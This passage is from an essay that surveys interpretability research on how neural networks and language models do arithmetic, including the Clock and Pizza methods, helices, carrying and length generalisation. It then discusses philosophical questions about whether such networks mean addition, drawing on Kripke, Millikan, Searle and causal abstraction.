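For 152.9° and 22.3°, this gives (−0.890 × 0.925) − (0.455 × 0.379), or about −0.996, which is the cosine of 175.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between its position and 175.2°. The number 12 scores 1, the highest possible. But 20 is only 3.2° away from 12 on this circle and scores 0.998, so a small inaccuracy could produce the wrong answer. The other four circles separate the two numbers. The table labels each circle by how many times counting from 0 to 113 goes around it.

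| Full turns | Score for 12 | Score for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network counts some circles more heavily than others, which the table ignores, but 12 still comes out on top.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's activity. Removing the activity belonging to the five circles reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing the activity belonging to all the other possible circles improved it slightly. They also found that the circles had formed gradually while the network still seemed only to have memorised its examples. The sudden improvement came later, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113.

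### Another way to use a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and showed that similar networks, trained to add modulo 59, can learn a different one. The Clock method multiplies using *attention*, the mechanism in a transformer that controls how much each part of the input contributes to the result. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the network learned the other method, which they called the Pizza.

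On a clock face, for example, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1 all equal 1. The points halfway between the two numbers in each pair lie on a single line through the centre, which runs from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so a network can add by averaging the positions of the two numbers and finding the nearest line. This needs only absolute values, which networks of this kind compute more easily than products.

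The method is less reliable for numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite each other, but some are nearly so. The network compensates by using several circles at once. It got 32.8 per cent of all sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock network got every sum right with three.

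Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two methods by the scores they produce. Unlike the Clock method, the Pizza method gives the correct answer a score that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Once the researchers had isolated a circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side or arranged the numbers in shapes other than circles.

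Whether Clock and Pizza are different methods depends on how much detail a description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. In the networks, each group of neurons favours answers at roughly equal intervals (about four apart in one group), and together the groups single out one answer.

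Researchers can also miss a network's method by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks that multiply modulo 113 had seemed to use a much messier procedure than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to an analysis suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found the same kind of sparse circular pattern as in networks that add.

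### How language models represent numbers

Language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict the next piece of a text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, each with six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent.

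They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles and a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so they show whether a number is even, its remainder when divided by 5, its last digit and its last two digits. The line shows roughly how large it is. A circle combined with a line makes a spiral, or *helix*. For 68 + 57, the circles indicate a number that ends in 25. That fits both 25 and 125, so something else, such as the line, must distinguish them.

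To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. For example, when GPT-J was working on 31 + 57, they would replace its representation of 31 with the helix they had calculated for 68, and measure how much the score for 125 rose. At the best point in the network, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted GPT-J's own full representation of the number and 3.09 when they used a smooth curve without circles.

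They concluded that the three models add by the Clock method. In GPT-J, a few attention components bring the two helices together, the middle layers form the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers patched only sums that GPT-J got right, so the account does not explain the fifth it got wrong. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving simple equations, the helix also captured less of what the model used than a general-purpose statistical summary did.

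Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math with a Bag of Heuristics*. As Kantamneni and Tegmark report it, language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb carried out by particular neurons, not with a definite algorithm. For example, one neuron might favour even answers while another favours answers between 120 and 130.

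*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. Each cluster of these neurons computes the sum modulo a different number. A neuron that responds only to the last digit of the sum can therefore be part of a method that gives the whole sum, even though it looks like a rule of thumb on its own.

### One adder for several tasks

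Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by moving six places round. It uses the same 28 neurons to do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

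The researchers showed this by patching in both directions. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of a question about months into a sum, the model tended to answer with a number, such as 14 for six months after August. Sometimes it answered 114 instead. All the circles they found repeat after 100 numbers or fewer, so none of them distinguishes 14 from 114.

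Patching also showed where some mistakes came from. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as which month is twenty months after October. Among the month questions it got wrong, the researchers recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, which for 30 is June.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) used a smaller network to test reuse more completely. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b = 17, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. Attention finds the number assigned to the letter, and a single component then does the addition, whether the problem uses letters or numbers. When the researchers ran that component on its own for every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94 per cent of the time.

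The training data left out about 30 per cent of pairs in every form. If it left out 1 + 3, it also left out "c = 1, c + 3". The network still got 99.4 per cent of a test set of these excluded sums right. It needed to see at least a quarter of all pairs to generalise in this way. The test used only the 59 numbers from training, so it covered new combinations of those numbers but not larger numbers.

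### Periodic patterns that do no arithmetic

Many other models represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these patterns in transformers, other kinds of language model, and older systems that only record which words occur near each other. The patterns also appear in how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

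Such patterns therefore do not show that a network has organised numbers in a way it could use. To test for this, the researchers used a *probe*, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The pattern that repeats every ten numbers was stronger in the LSTM, but a probe did no better than guessing when reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations. On the transformer, it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

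Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies. A transformer trained on this text still had the periodic patterns, but the probe failed. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues', for inferring too much from such patterns. The criticism applies less to the modulo-113 result, which also rests on what happened when Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles.

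### Carrying

Sums of longer numbers require carrying. People who add by columns start on the right, so they know each carry before they need it. Language models usually write the leftmost digit first, so they have to work out any carry from the columns to the right before writing those columns down.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds, using 10,000 problems that each sum three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 168 + 257 + 274 = 699, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 18 and the units digits to 19. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99, which rounds down to a carry of 1, so the first digit is 6. If the model's estimate is slightly too high and reaches 2, the model carries 2 and writes 7.

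Wen and colleagues found that mistakes were off by one and occurred mostly when the carry potential was close to a whole number, as this account predicts. They also found that probes could often read the correct digit from the model's activity when the model was about to write the wrong one. They could correct many of the mistakes by checking the probes' readings against one another. As with the questions about months, a wrong answer need not mean that the network lacked the information to give the right one.

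### Longer numbers

Column addition uses the same steps for numbers of any length, but networks that add numbers of one length well often fail on longer ones. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, cite several studies of this failure, including Yan and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025). They connect the problem with Kripke's sceptic, since a model's finite training data are consistent with many ways of continuing to new cases, and they report new experiments.

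In one set of experiments, researchers further trained language models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on sums with longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
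| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The column labels in the last row mark each digit's place, so that units line up with units and tens with tens. They do not help the model carry, yet they improved its accuracy on longer numbers more than anything else Barman and colleagues tried on it. At least part of the difficulty is therefore in keeping track of the digits. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to apply the procedure to it.

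After ordinary training on addition, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's activity only 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Additional training on the structure of numbers raised this to 84.8 per cent. Despite this better internal information about the sum, the model's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in its training was still only 0.1 per cent.

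### Supplying the rule

Barman and colleagues also tried putting the rule for addition in the prompt. It is the column method, set out so that each step records the digits left to add, the carry and the answer so far. For 68 + 57 the steps are:

| Step | Numbers left | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 68 and 57 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 6 and 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 25 |

The final carry goes in front, which gives 125. The researchers asked each model to write out every step and then the sum, for 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

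Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, got 90 per cent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is about twice as large, got 82 per cent right with five-digit numbers and none with 35-digit numbers. The smaller models got less than 5 per cent right with 25-digit numbers.

Accuracy should fall somewhat on longer sums, because they give more chances for a slip. If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, a model that got 90 per cent of five-step sums right would get about 48 per cent of 35-step sums right. Qwen3-32B did somewhat worse than that. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct should have got about 25 per cent right, so accumulated ordinary slips do not explain its failure.

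Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came after a correct series of written steps. In the other 66 cases, the model may have found the sum in some other way, or it may have followed the rule and made mistakes in writing the steps down. The scores do not show which.

Applying a formula to large numbers was also harder than finding it. The researchers gave models word problems, such as working out a farmer's income from the eggs she has left to sell, and asked for a general formula. Qwen3-32B gave the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. When it then applied these formulas to similar problems with new numbers, it got 181 of the 191 right, but only 90 with the most extreme range of numbers.

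A test involving "all" gave a similar result. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive. In some prompts they told the model to assume the answer is yes, go through the list from left to right, and change the answer on reaching a counterexample. This helped with short and moderately long lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. In a related experiment, training models on the intermediate steps of such a procedure let them handle longer lists but did not prevent the collapse.

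The models named here date from 2025 or earlier and are far from the strongest of 2026, so their results do not show how long a sum today's leading systems could do unaided. The models also had to do the arithmetic themselves. A system that can run a program can use ordinary software, which reliably adds numbers with thousands of digits, and the system's accuracy then depends mainly on copying the digits correctly. Barman and colleagues say that tools might let models go further.

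### Predicting answers to new inputs

When two networks give the same answers, researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether they use the same method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built examples of this using networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One kind of method sorts the list and checks the result, while another looks for duplicates. They wrote six such methods directly into transformers and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

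Their comparison of the networks' internal representations separated the sorting methods from the counting methods. On a scale where a higher score means the representations are harder to tell apart, two networks with different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01. They also cite a result that one algorithm can fit several *circuits* (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

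The difference between two methods matters most when they give different answers on inputs that training did not cover. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created such a case with strings of brackets. A network might learn to accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only if the brackets are also properly nested. The string ")(" passes the counting test but fails the nesting test. They left all such strings out of the training data, so both rules fitted every training example.

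The researchers trained 270 transformers, all of which reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On strings like ")(", most of the networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a small group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. The networks in this group did not use that rule on familiar strings, since they correctly rejected many that began with an opening bracket. The researchers think the rule was left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only for the kinds of string they had seen.

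All the networks were nearly perfect on familiar strings, so their accuracy there could not predict which rule each would follow. Their design gave some indication. Transformers with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers sometimes did, depending partly on the penalty on large weights and on the random numbers used to start training.

The networks' internal activity on familiar strings was a better guide to which rule they would follow on new ones. Some networks had attention components that consistently picked out the places where a string had closed more brackets than it had opened, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled such components, they found that some had been making the network less likely to follow that rule. The components were therefore good evidence of which rule a network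 would follow, even when they didn't cause it to follow that rule.

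## Whether a network that adds means addition

Someone who has traced a sum through a network might claim that it gives correct sums, that it carries out a method of adding, or that it means addition. Each claim needs different evidence. A printed table of sums gives correct answers without carrying out any method. The same answers can also fit several rules, as they did in the networks trained on strings of brackets.

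Researchers have good evidence of how the network that adds modulo 113 works, since its accuracy fell to chance when they removed its five circles. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain why meaning is a further question. They distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state used in the computation, from its content, what it represents. A position on one of the circles is a vehicle. Finding that position and showing how it affects the answer does not yet determine which number it stands for.

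### One network, 112 readings

When the network answers "12" to "68 + 57", the answer seems to mean that 68 plus 57 is 12 modulo 113. But the answer is also correct if every numeral stands for twice its usual number, still modulo 113. Twice 57 is 114, so "57" would stand for 1. "68" would stand for 23 and "12" for 24, and 23 + 1 = 24. Multiplying by other numbers works too.

| Multiply every number by | "68" | "57" | "12" | What the answer means |
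|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 57 | 12 | 68 + 57 = 12 |
| 2 | 23 | 1 | 24 | 23 + 1 = 24 |
| 3 | 91 | 58 | 36 | 91 + 58 = 36 |
| 112 | 45 | 56 | 101 | 45 + 56 = 101 |

If a + b = c, then ka + kb = kc, so every sum in the table stays true when each numeral stands for k times its usual number. If k is 0, all the numerals stand for 0, but because 113 is prime, any k from 1 to 112 gives each numeral a different number. No other reading lets "+" mean addition, because once "1" stands for k, "1 + 1 = 2" is true only if "2" stands for 2k, and so on through the table. Exactly 112 readings therefore make all 12,769 sums true. Exchanging 3 and 7 among the ordinary numbers also changed the meaning of "+", but here "+" stands for addition on every reading, and it is still undetermined whether the network's answer is about 68, 57 and 12.

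The network's method does not settle this either. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round one of its circles 14 times. If every numeral stands for twice its usual number, counting from 0 to 113 goes round the same circle 7 times. The circles with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns then have 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26 turns, two of them running backwards, and the network still adds by turning through angles.

Training doesn't seem to single out one set of circles as more natural than the others. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that when a network with 1,024 neurons learned to add modulo 15, its neurons were spread almost evenly over all the possible circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) even uses the relabelling as a tool, multiplying both inputs by a suitable number so that neurons with different circles can be compared.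 After this step, neurons from Clock and Pizza networks look alike, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

If every ordinary whole number has a numeral, addition requires "1" to stand for 1, which determines what the other numerals stand for. If "1" stood for 2, "2" would have to stand for 4 and "3" for 6, and no numeral would stand for an odd number. Modulo 113, "1" can stand for 2, because the multiples of 2 run through 112 and then continue with 1, 3 and 5, so every number still has a numeral.

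A person who had memorised the modulo-113 table in an unfamiliar script would be no better off than the network. She could get every sum right without knowing which sign stood for 1. People who use arithmetic modulo 12 to tell the time are better off, because they associate "1" with waiting one hour. Using the same numerals for multiplication would help too, because if "1" stood for k, "1 × 1 = 1" would be true only if k × k = k, which leaves k = 1.

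But some human mathematics has the same gap. Mathematicians introduce i as a square root of −1, but −i is also one, and exchanging the two throughout preserves every sum and product of complex numbers. Nothing in this arithmetic determines which of the two "i" names, and few mathematicians think they have missed something. A structuralist could say the same about the network. If the network is only about the structure that addition gives to 113 things, there is no further fact about which thing is which. This reply is reasonable, but it credits the network with less than a person who thinks that 1 + 1 = 2 has.

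### What text can tie a numeral to

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the view that an internal structure represents whatever it resembles in structure. He thinks such resemblance is too common to be enough, and that a system must also exploit it, so that the resemblance explains why the system succeeds at some task. This condition is sensible, but it does not settle which of the 112 readings is correct. The network exploits a match between its circles and addition modulo 113, and all the readings describe that match equally well.

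Language models use numerals for much more than one table, so they are a better case. Williams's main worry about them is that many deal only with text. He discusses a thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The islanders write about coconuts, but the octopus has never encountered one, so it is hard to see how its messages could be about coconuts.

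An octopus that encounters only messages never encounters a coconut, but it does encounter numbers, because a message can contain three words or seven dots. If it learned to reply "seven" to a message of seven dots, it would be using the word for a number it had encountered. A causal theorist who explains SEVEN by flocks of seven sheep could therefore explain a language model's "seven" by lists of seven items. This would rule out the reading on which "seven" stands for 14. It would not explain words for numbers too large for any list, but flocks do not explain people's words for those numbers either.

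### What counts as carrying out a method

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a system implements an algorithm if we can translate the system's states into the algorithm's steps so that interfering with the system has the effects that the algorithm predicts. An algorithm predicts such effects because changing the result of one step changes later ones in a definite way.

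Their main example is a game with two pairs of pictures, in which the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. If a network uses this algorithm, overwriting its record of the second result with the opposite result should reverse its answer. In one trained network, researchers could not find a group of neurons that recorded such a result by itself. They found the record when they measured the neurons' activity along rotated axes, each of which combined several neurons.

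A rotation is a modest translation, but others are more questionable. A system might check the first pair and then work out the answer from all four pictures at once, without checking the second pair separately. We could still define "the second pair matches" as "the first pair matches if and only if the answer is yes". If we also count some rewiring of the system as changing that result, the system implements the original algorithm.

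Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others. It shows that if any translation is allowed, every network that gets a task right implements every algorithm for that task, provided that the network is large enough and its layers are roughly one-to-one. By that standard, such a network trained to add modulo 113 uses the Clock method, the Pizza method and every other method of adding modulo 113. The translations are so complicated that even flexible neural networks failed to learn them in experiments.

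Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition but argue that only some implementations explain much, namely those that let researchers predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child who can play the game with shapes and faces really compares pairs, she should also manage with arrows pointing up and down. Researchers do choose among descriptions this way, but whether a network "really" uses an algorithm then depends partly on what they want to predict. The same difficulty arises for people, since a brain that adds could implement many algorithms under strange enough translations. A naturalist must explain why simple translations count, much as Lewis had to explain why natural meanings do.

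### Adding badly or doing something narrower

Suppose a network almost always agrees with an algorithm but gives one wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that we could say the network has misrepresented something, or that it perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm with an exception built in. They mention two reasons to call the wrong answer a mistake. The network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, and the simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do next.

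When a model errs only occasionally, as when it gets 98 per cent of two-digit sums right, its answers are easier to predict if we suppose that it adds and sometimes fails than if we write its failures into the rule. But the Llama model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits got almost none of the longer sums right, so predictions made by adding would nearly always be wrong beyond that length. The best predictor of its answers is bounded addition, together with a description of its errors on longer sums.

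A dispositional theory leads to a similar conclusion. The model's dispositions to answer on short sums are normal, general and stable in Warren's sense, but it also has a stable disposition to get long sums wrong. Someone might object that the conditions for long sums are not normal. Labels for each digit's place helped another model with longer sums, so perhaps this model can add but loses track of the digits' places. However, a network has no natural surroundings that fix which prompts are normal, and if its developers decide which are, the theory relies on what the developers have in mind.

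A dispositional theory works better for the modulo-113 network than for people. Researchers can run all 12,769 problems, so no sums are out of reach where a quus-like rival could differ from addition. The theory still cannot determine which of the 112 readings is correct.

If naturalness can outweigh some misfit with use, the Llama model might mean addition even though it fails on long sums. If naturalness only breaks ties, the model cannot mean addition, because the bounded rule fits its behaviour better. Readers who found it odd to let naturalness overrule use for "poiu" may find it odd here too.

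Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to decline gradually on harder cases, as memory and precision run short, and they take a sudden collapse as evidence that it has not learned the rule. But a person adding in her head might collapse just as suddenly, perhaps at four or five digits. If she can continue column by column on paper, memory was the obstacle. A fair test of a network would likewise let it write out its steps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct failed on 35-digit sums even when it wrote out every step, so a lack of working space does not fully explain its failure.

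People do not always apply such strict tests to one another. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares children with o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly, but got only 69.2 per cent of the products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A nine-year-old who did as well on four-digit numbers would pass her exam without being asked for longer products. If we would say that she means multiplication, the model's errors on longer products are not enough reason to deny that it does too.

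### Training as selection

Evolutionary theories need a process of selection, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is one. Training keeps weight changes that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive, so the weights have the function of doing what reduced the errors. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière. If training gives a state the function of representing one thing, the state is in error when something else activates it.

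This explains the function of the modulo-113 network well. The network's success on the training problems also fits a rule that gives sums for those problems and anything for the rest. But the circles replaced the memorised answers because they produced the same correct answers with smaller weights. Which problems were in the training set is not part of that explanation, so Millikan would presumably leave the restriction out, as she left out the quoverfly clause. The untrained problems are also scattered among the trained ones, and there are no larger numbers to consider. However, training rewards only outputting the right symbol, and the right symbol is the same on all 112 readings.

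The length of the numbers raises a harder question. A defender of Millikan can say that the Llama model has the purpose of adding numbers of any length and fails at it beyond 15 digits, just as flies with a blind spot would fail at their purpose. An opponent can answer that training kept a mechanism that works only on short numbers, and that this limited mechanism explains the model's success. A pupil's lessons are also finite, but she retains the column method from them, which explains her success on short sums and also works on many longer ones. She therefore has a better claim than this model to mean more than bounded addition. For inaccessible numbers, however, selection gives her no better claim than it gives the model.

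Models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text are first trained to predict what a writer will write next, and writers make mistakes. If the writer regularly forgets to carry, the best prediction after "68 + 57 =" may be "115". Such a model's function is to continue texts, and giving sums is only one means of doing that. Further training that rewards correct answers would bring its function closer to adding. Parts of a model may also have their own functions, as a heart does in an animal. The 28 neurons that supply sums for months, hours and plain arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B contribute to good predictions by adding, so their function could be to add even if the model's is not.

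On these theories, content depends on a history of selection, so identical systems can differ in content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary exact duplicate of a person, who comes into being by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman would not have settled content at first, because he has no history. A network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained adder would also lack settled content at first. It would still give the same sums, so this would make no difference to its users.

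### Stating and proving the laws

According to inferential role theories, the network that adds modulo 113 hardly has a concept of addition, because it has no word for "every" and draws no conclusions from one sum about another. Many language models can state the recursion equations for addition, explain them to a pupil and prove by induction that x + y = y + x. If this pattern of inference gives "+" its meaning for people, an inferentialist needs a reason to deny that it does so for a model.

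One reason might be that models can state rules without being able to use them. Barman and colleagues gave models a geometrical rule to apply to points with more and more coordinates. With the same rule, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score fell from 95 per cent with 4 coordinates to 55 per cent with 4,096. The opposite also happens. On 190 school addition and subtraction word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 25.3 percentage points lower when it had to give a formula than when it had to give the number. Neither gap sharply separates models from people. Children can add before they can write "a + b", and a person who understands a geometrical rule would probably make a mistake before finishing 4,096 coordinates.

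The blog post raises a more serious doubt. A child's written steps are usually how she got the answer, but a model's are more output and may not show how it got the answer. This may be why Qwen3-32B got sums right after faulty steps. The post compares correcting a model's written reasoning with Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise, who accepts every statement of a rule of inference and still will not draw the conclusion. If a model stated the recursion equations but kept answering "5" to "68 + 57", we would doubt that it meant by them what we do, as we would with a pupil.

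A model whose reasoning and answers did fit together would have passed the test that people pass. It would still have failed a harder test, because its inferences, like people's, would be compatible with a longer series of numbers and with an "every" that leaves out inaccessible numbers.

### Borrowed meaning

A pupil learns "plus" from people who already use the word, so she does not have to establish its meaning herself. Perhaps a network can also get its meaning from people. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) approaches the question through an imaginary bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. She cannot find the answer in the network's weights, and the bank says that the same initial program, trained on other examples, could have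 judged people's political affiliation instead.

Cappelen and Dever favour *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on things outside a system, such as its causal history. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and this history helps explain why its output is about credit. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to how humans use language, so they propose more abstract versions that could also apply to machines.

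A history of this kind could select one of the 112 readings, because the researchers who trained the network used "68" for 68, but the training examples alone could not. If another team used each numeral for twice its usual number, their list of true sums modulo 113 would contain the same strings of symbols. The two teams could produce identical networks from identical files, and only their use of the numerals would differ. So the network's numerals have a determinate meaning only if the meaning the researchers gave them counts as part of its history.

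Steffen Koch has argued that language models borrow reference from the people who wrote their training texts. On Kripke's account of names, someone who knows almost nothing about Einstein can still refer to him, because she picked up the name from others who referred to him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses texts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which, as someone might count the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring what the book was about. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about itself, which are weak evidence of how it works.

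According to the essay, a model's meaning comes instead from its designers, who intended it to give true answers. A thermostat can display a true temperature without having any intentions, because someone designed it to. On this view, an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT would state no truths. The account suits calculators well, but it is less clear what it implies for a model's adding mechanism, which nobody designed, although the developers presumably wanted the model to get sums right.

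Whichever account is correct, a naturalist still has to explain what the assessors, writers and designers mean, as with Kripke's machine. The network's "+" cannot be more determinate than theirs, because if nothing about people rules out a quus-like function that differs from addition only for inaccessible numbers, nothing the network borrows from them will rule it out. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Nunes and Antunes (2024) discuss in *Machines of Meaning*, called borrowed meaning "parasitic", like the meaning of the words in a book. Much of a pupil's meaning is borrowed too, but unlike a book, she can go on to count, buy things and correct others for herself.

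Kripke's communal answer depends on participation in a shared practice of correction. Barman and colleagues argue that a speaker belongs to such a practice, which is continuing, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. That is true, but the contrast is weaker for a model in use. People correct its answers, it may answer differently for the rest of the conversation, and its developers may use the corrections in later training. A cashier and a customer who rely on a model's total treat it much as they treat each other's. If being corrected and relied on in these ways is enough for us to say that a person means addition, some models come close to qualifying.

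### Networks without experience

If content comes from conscious experience, a network that has no experience has no content of its own, though its symbols could still mean something to the people who read them. Whether the network means addition then depends on whether it is conscious, and its sums give no evidence about that. People pass this test only because we take them to be conscious, since nothing in their experience seems to distinguish plus from a quus-like function either.

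John Searle made a related argument, the *Chinese room*, that does not rely on a theory of experience. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules, written in English, for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, although he does not. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that any machine that understands must have causal powers like the brain's.

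In a version of Searle's Chinese room with sums in an unfamiliar script, the man could follow rules for column addition without suspecting that the signs are numerals. So a human being can also carry out a method of adding without meaning addition. Nunes and Antunes reply to Searle that the man is one part of a larger system. If his rules amounted to a complete simulation of someone who knew Chinese, the system might understand Chinese even though he did not. They cite David Chalmers's principle that a simulation of a thing is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on functional organisation. This seems right for adding numerals, since a simulated calculator gives real sums. Theories of content disagree about whether it is also right for meaning addition. Millikan, for example, would deny it, because on her theory content also depends on history.

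### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think it is more useful to ask which mechanisms language models use for a task than to ask, yes or no, whether the models understand. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding.

- A model has *conceptual understanding* when one internal feature connects many ways of presenting the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge became active for descriptions in several languages and for pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
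- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. A model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal record of which squares held which player's discs.
- *Principled understanding* comes when a compact mechanism that covers many facts replaces memory of them one by one.

The network that adds modulo 113 is a clear example of principled understanding, because one method replaced thousands of stored answers. But it has little of the other two kinds of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe the three kinds as a hierarchy in which concepts come first. A person who grasped the principle of addition would normally also know which number "1" was, but the network connects its symbols only with one another.

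Their conditions also apply to rules other than addition. A network could have a compact mechanism for quus, with one part that adds and another that checks for numbers of 57 or more. It would understand quus about as well as the other network understands addition modulo 113. Degrees of understanding therefore measure how well a system has grasped some rule, and a theory of content still has to specify which rule.

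Beckmann and Queloz stress that models often use crude shortcuts alongside sophisticated mechanisms, which they regard as a difference from human thinking. The difference seems small in arithmetic. Most adults know 8 + 7 by heart, work out 68 + 57 by adding columns, and notice without doing either that 115 is too small to be the sum of 68 and 67.
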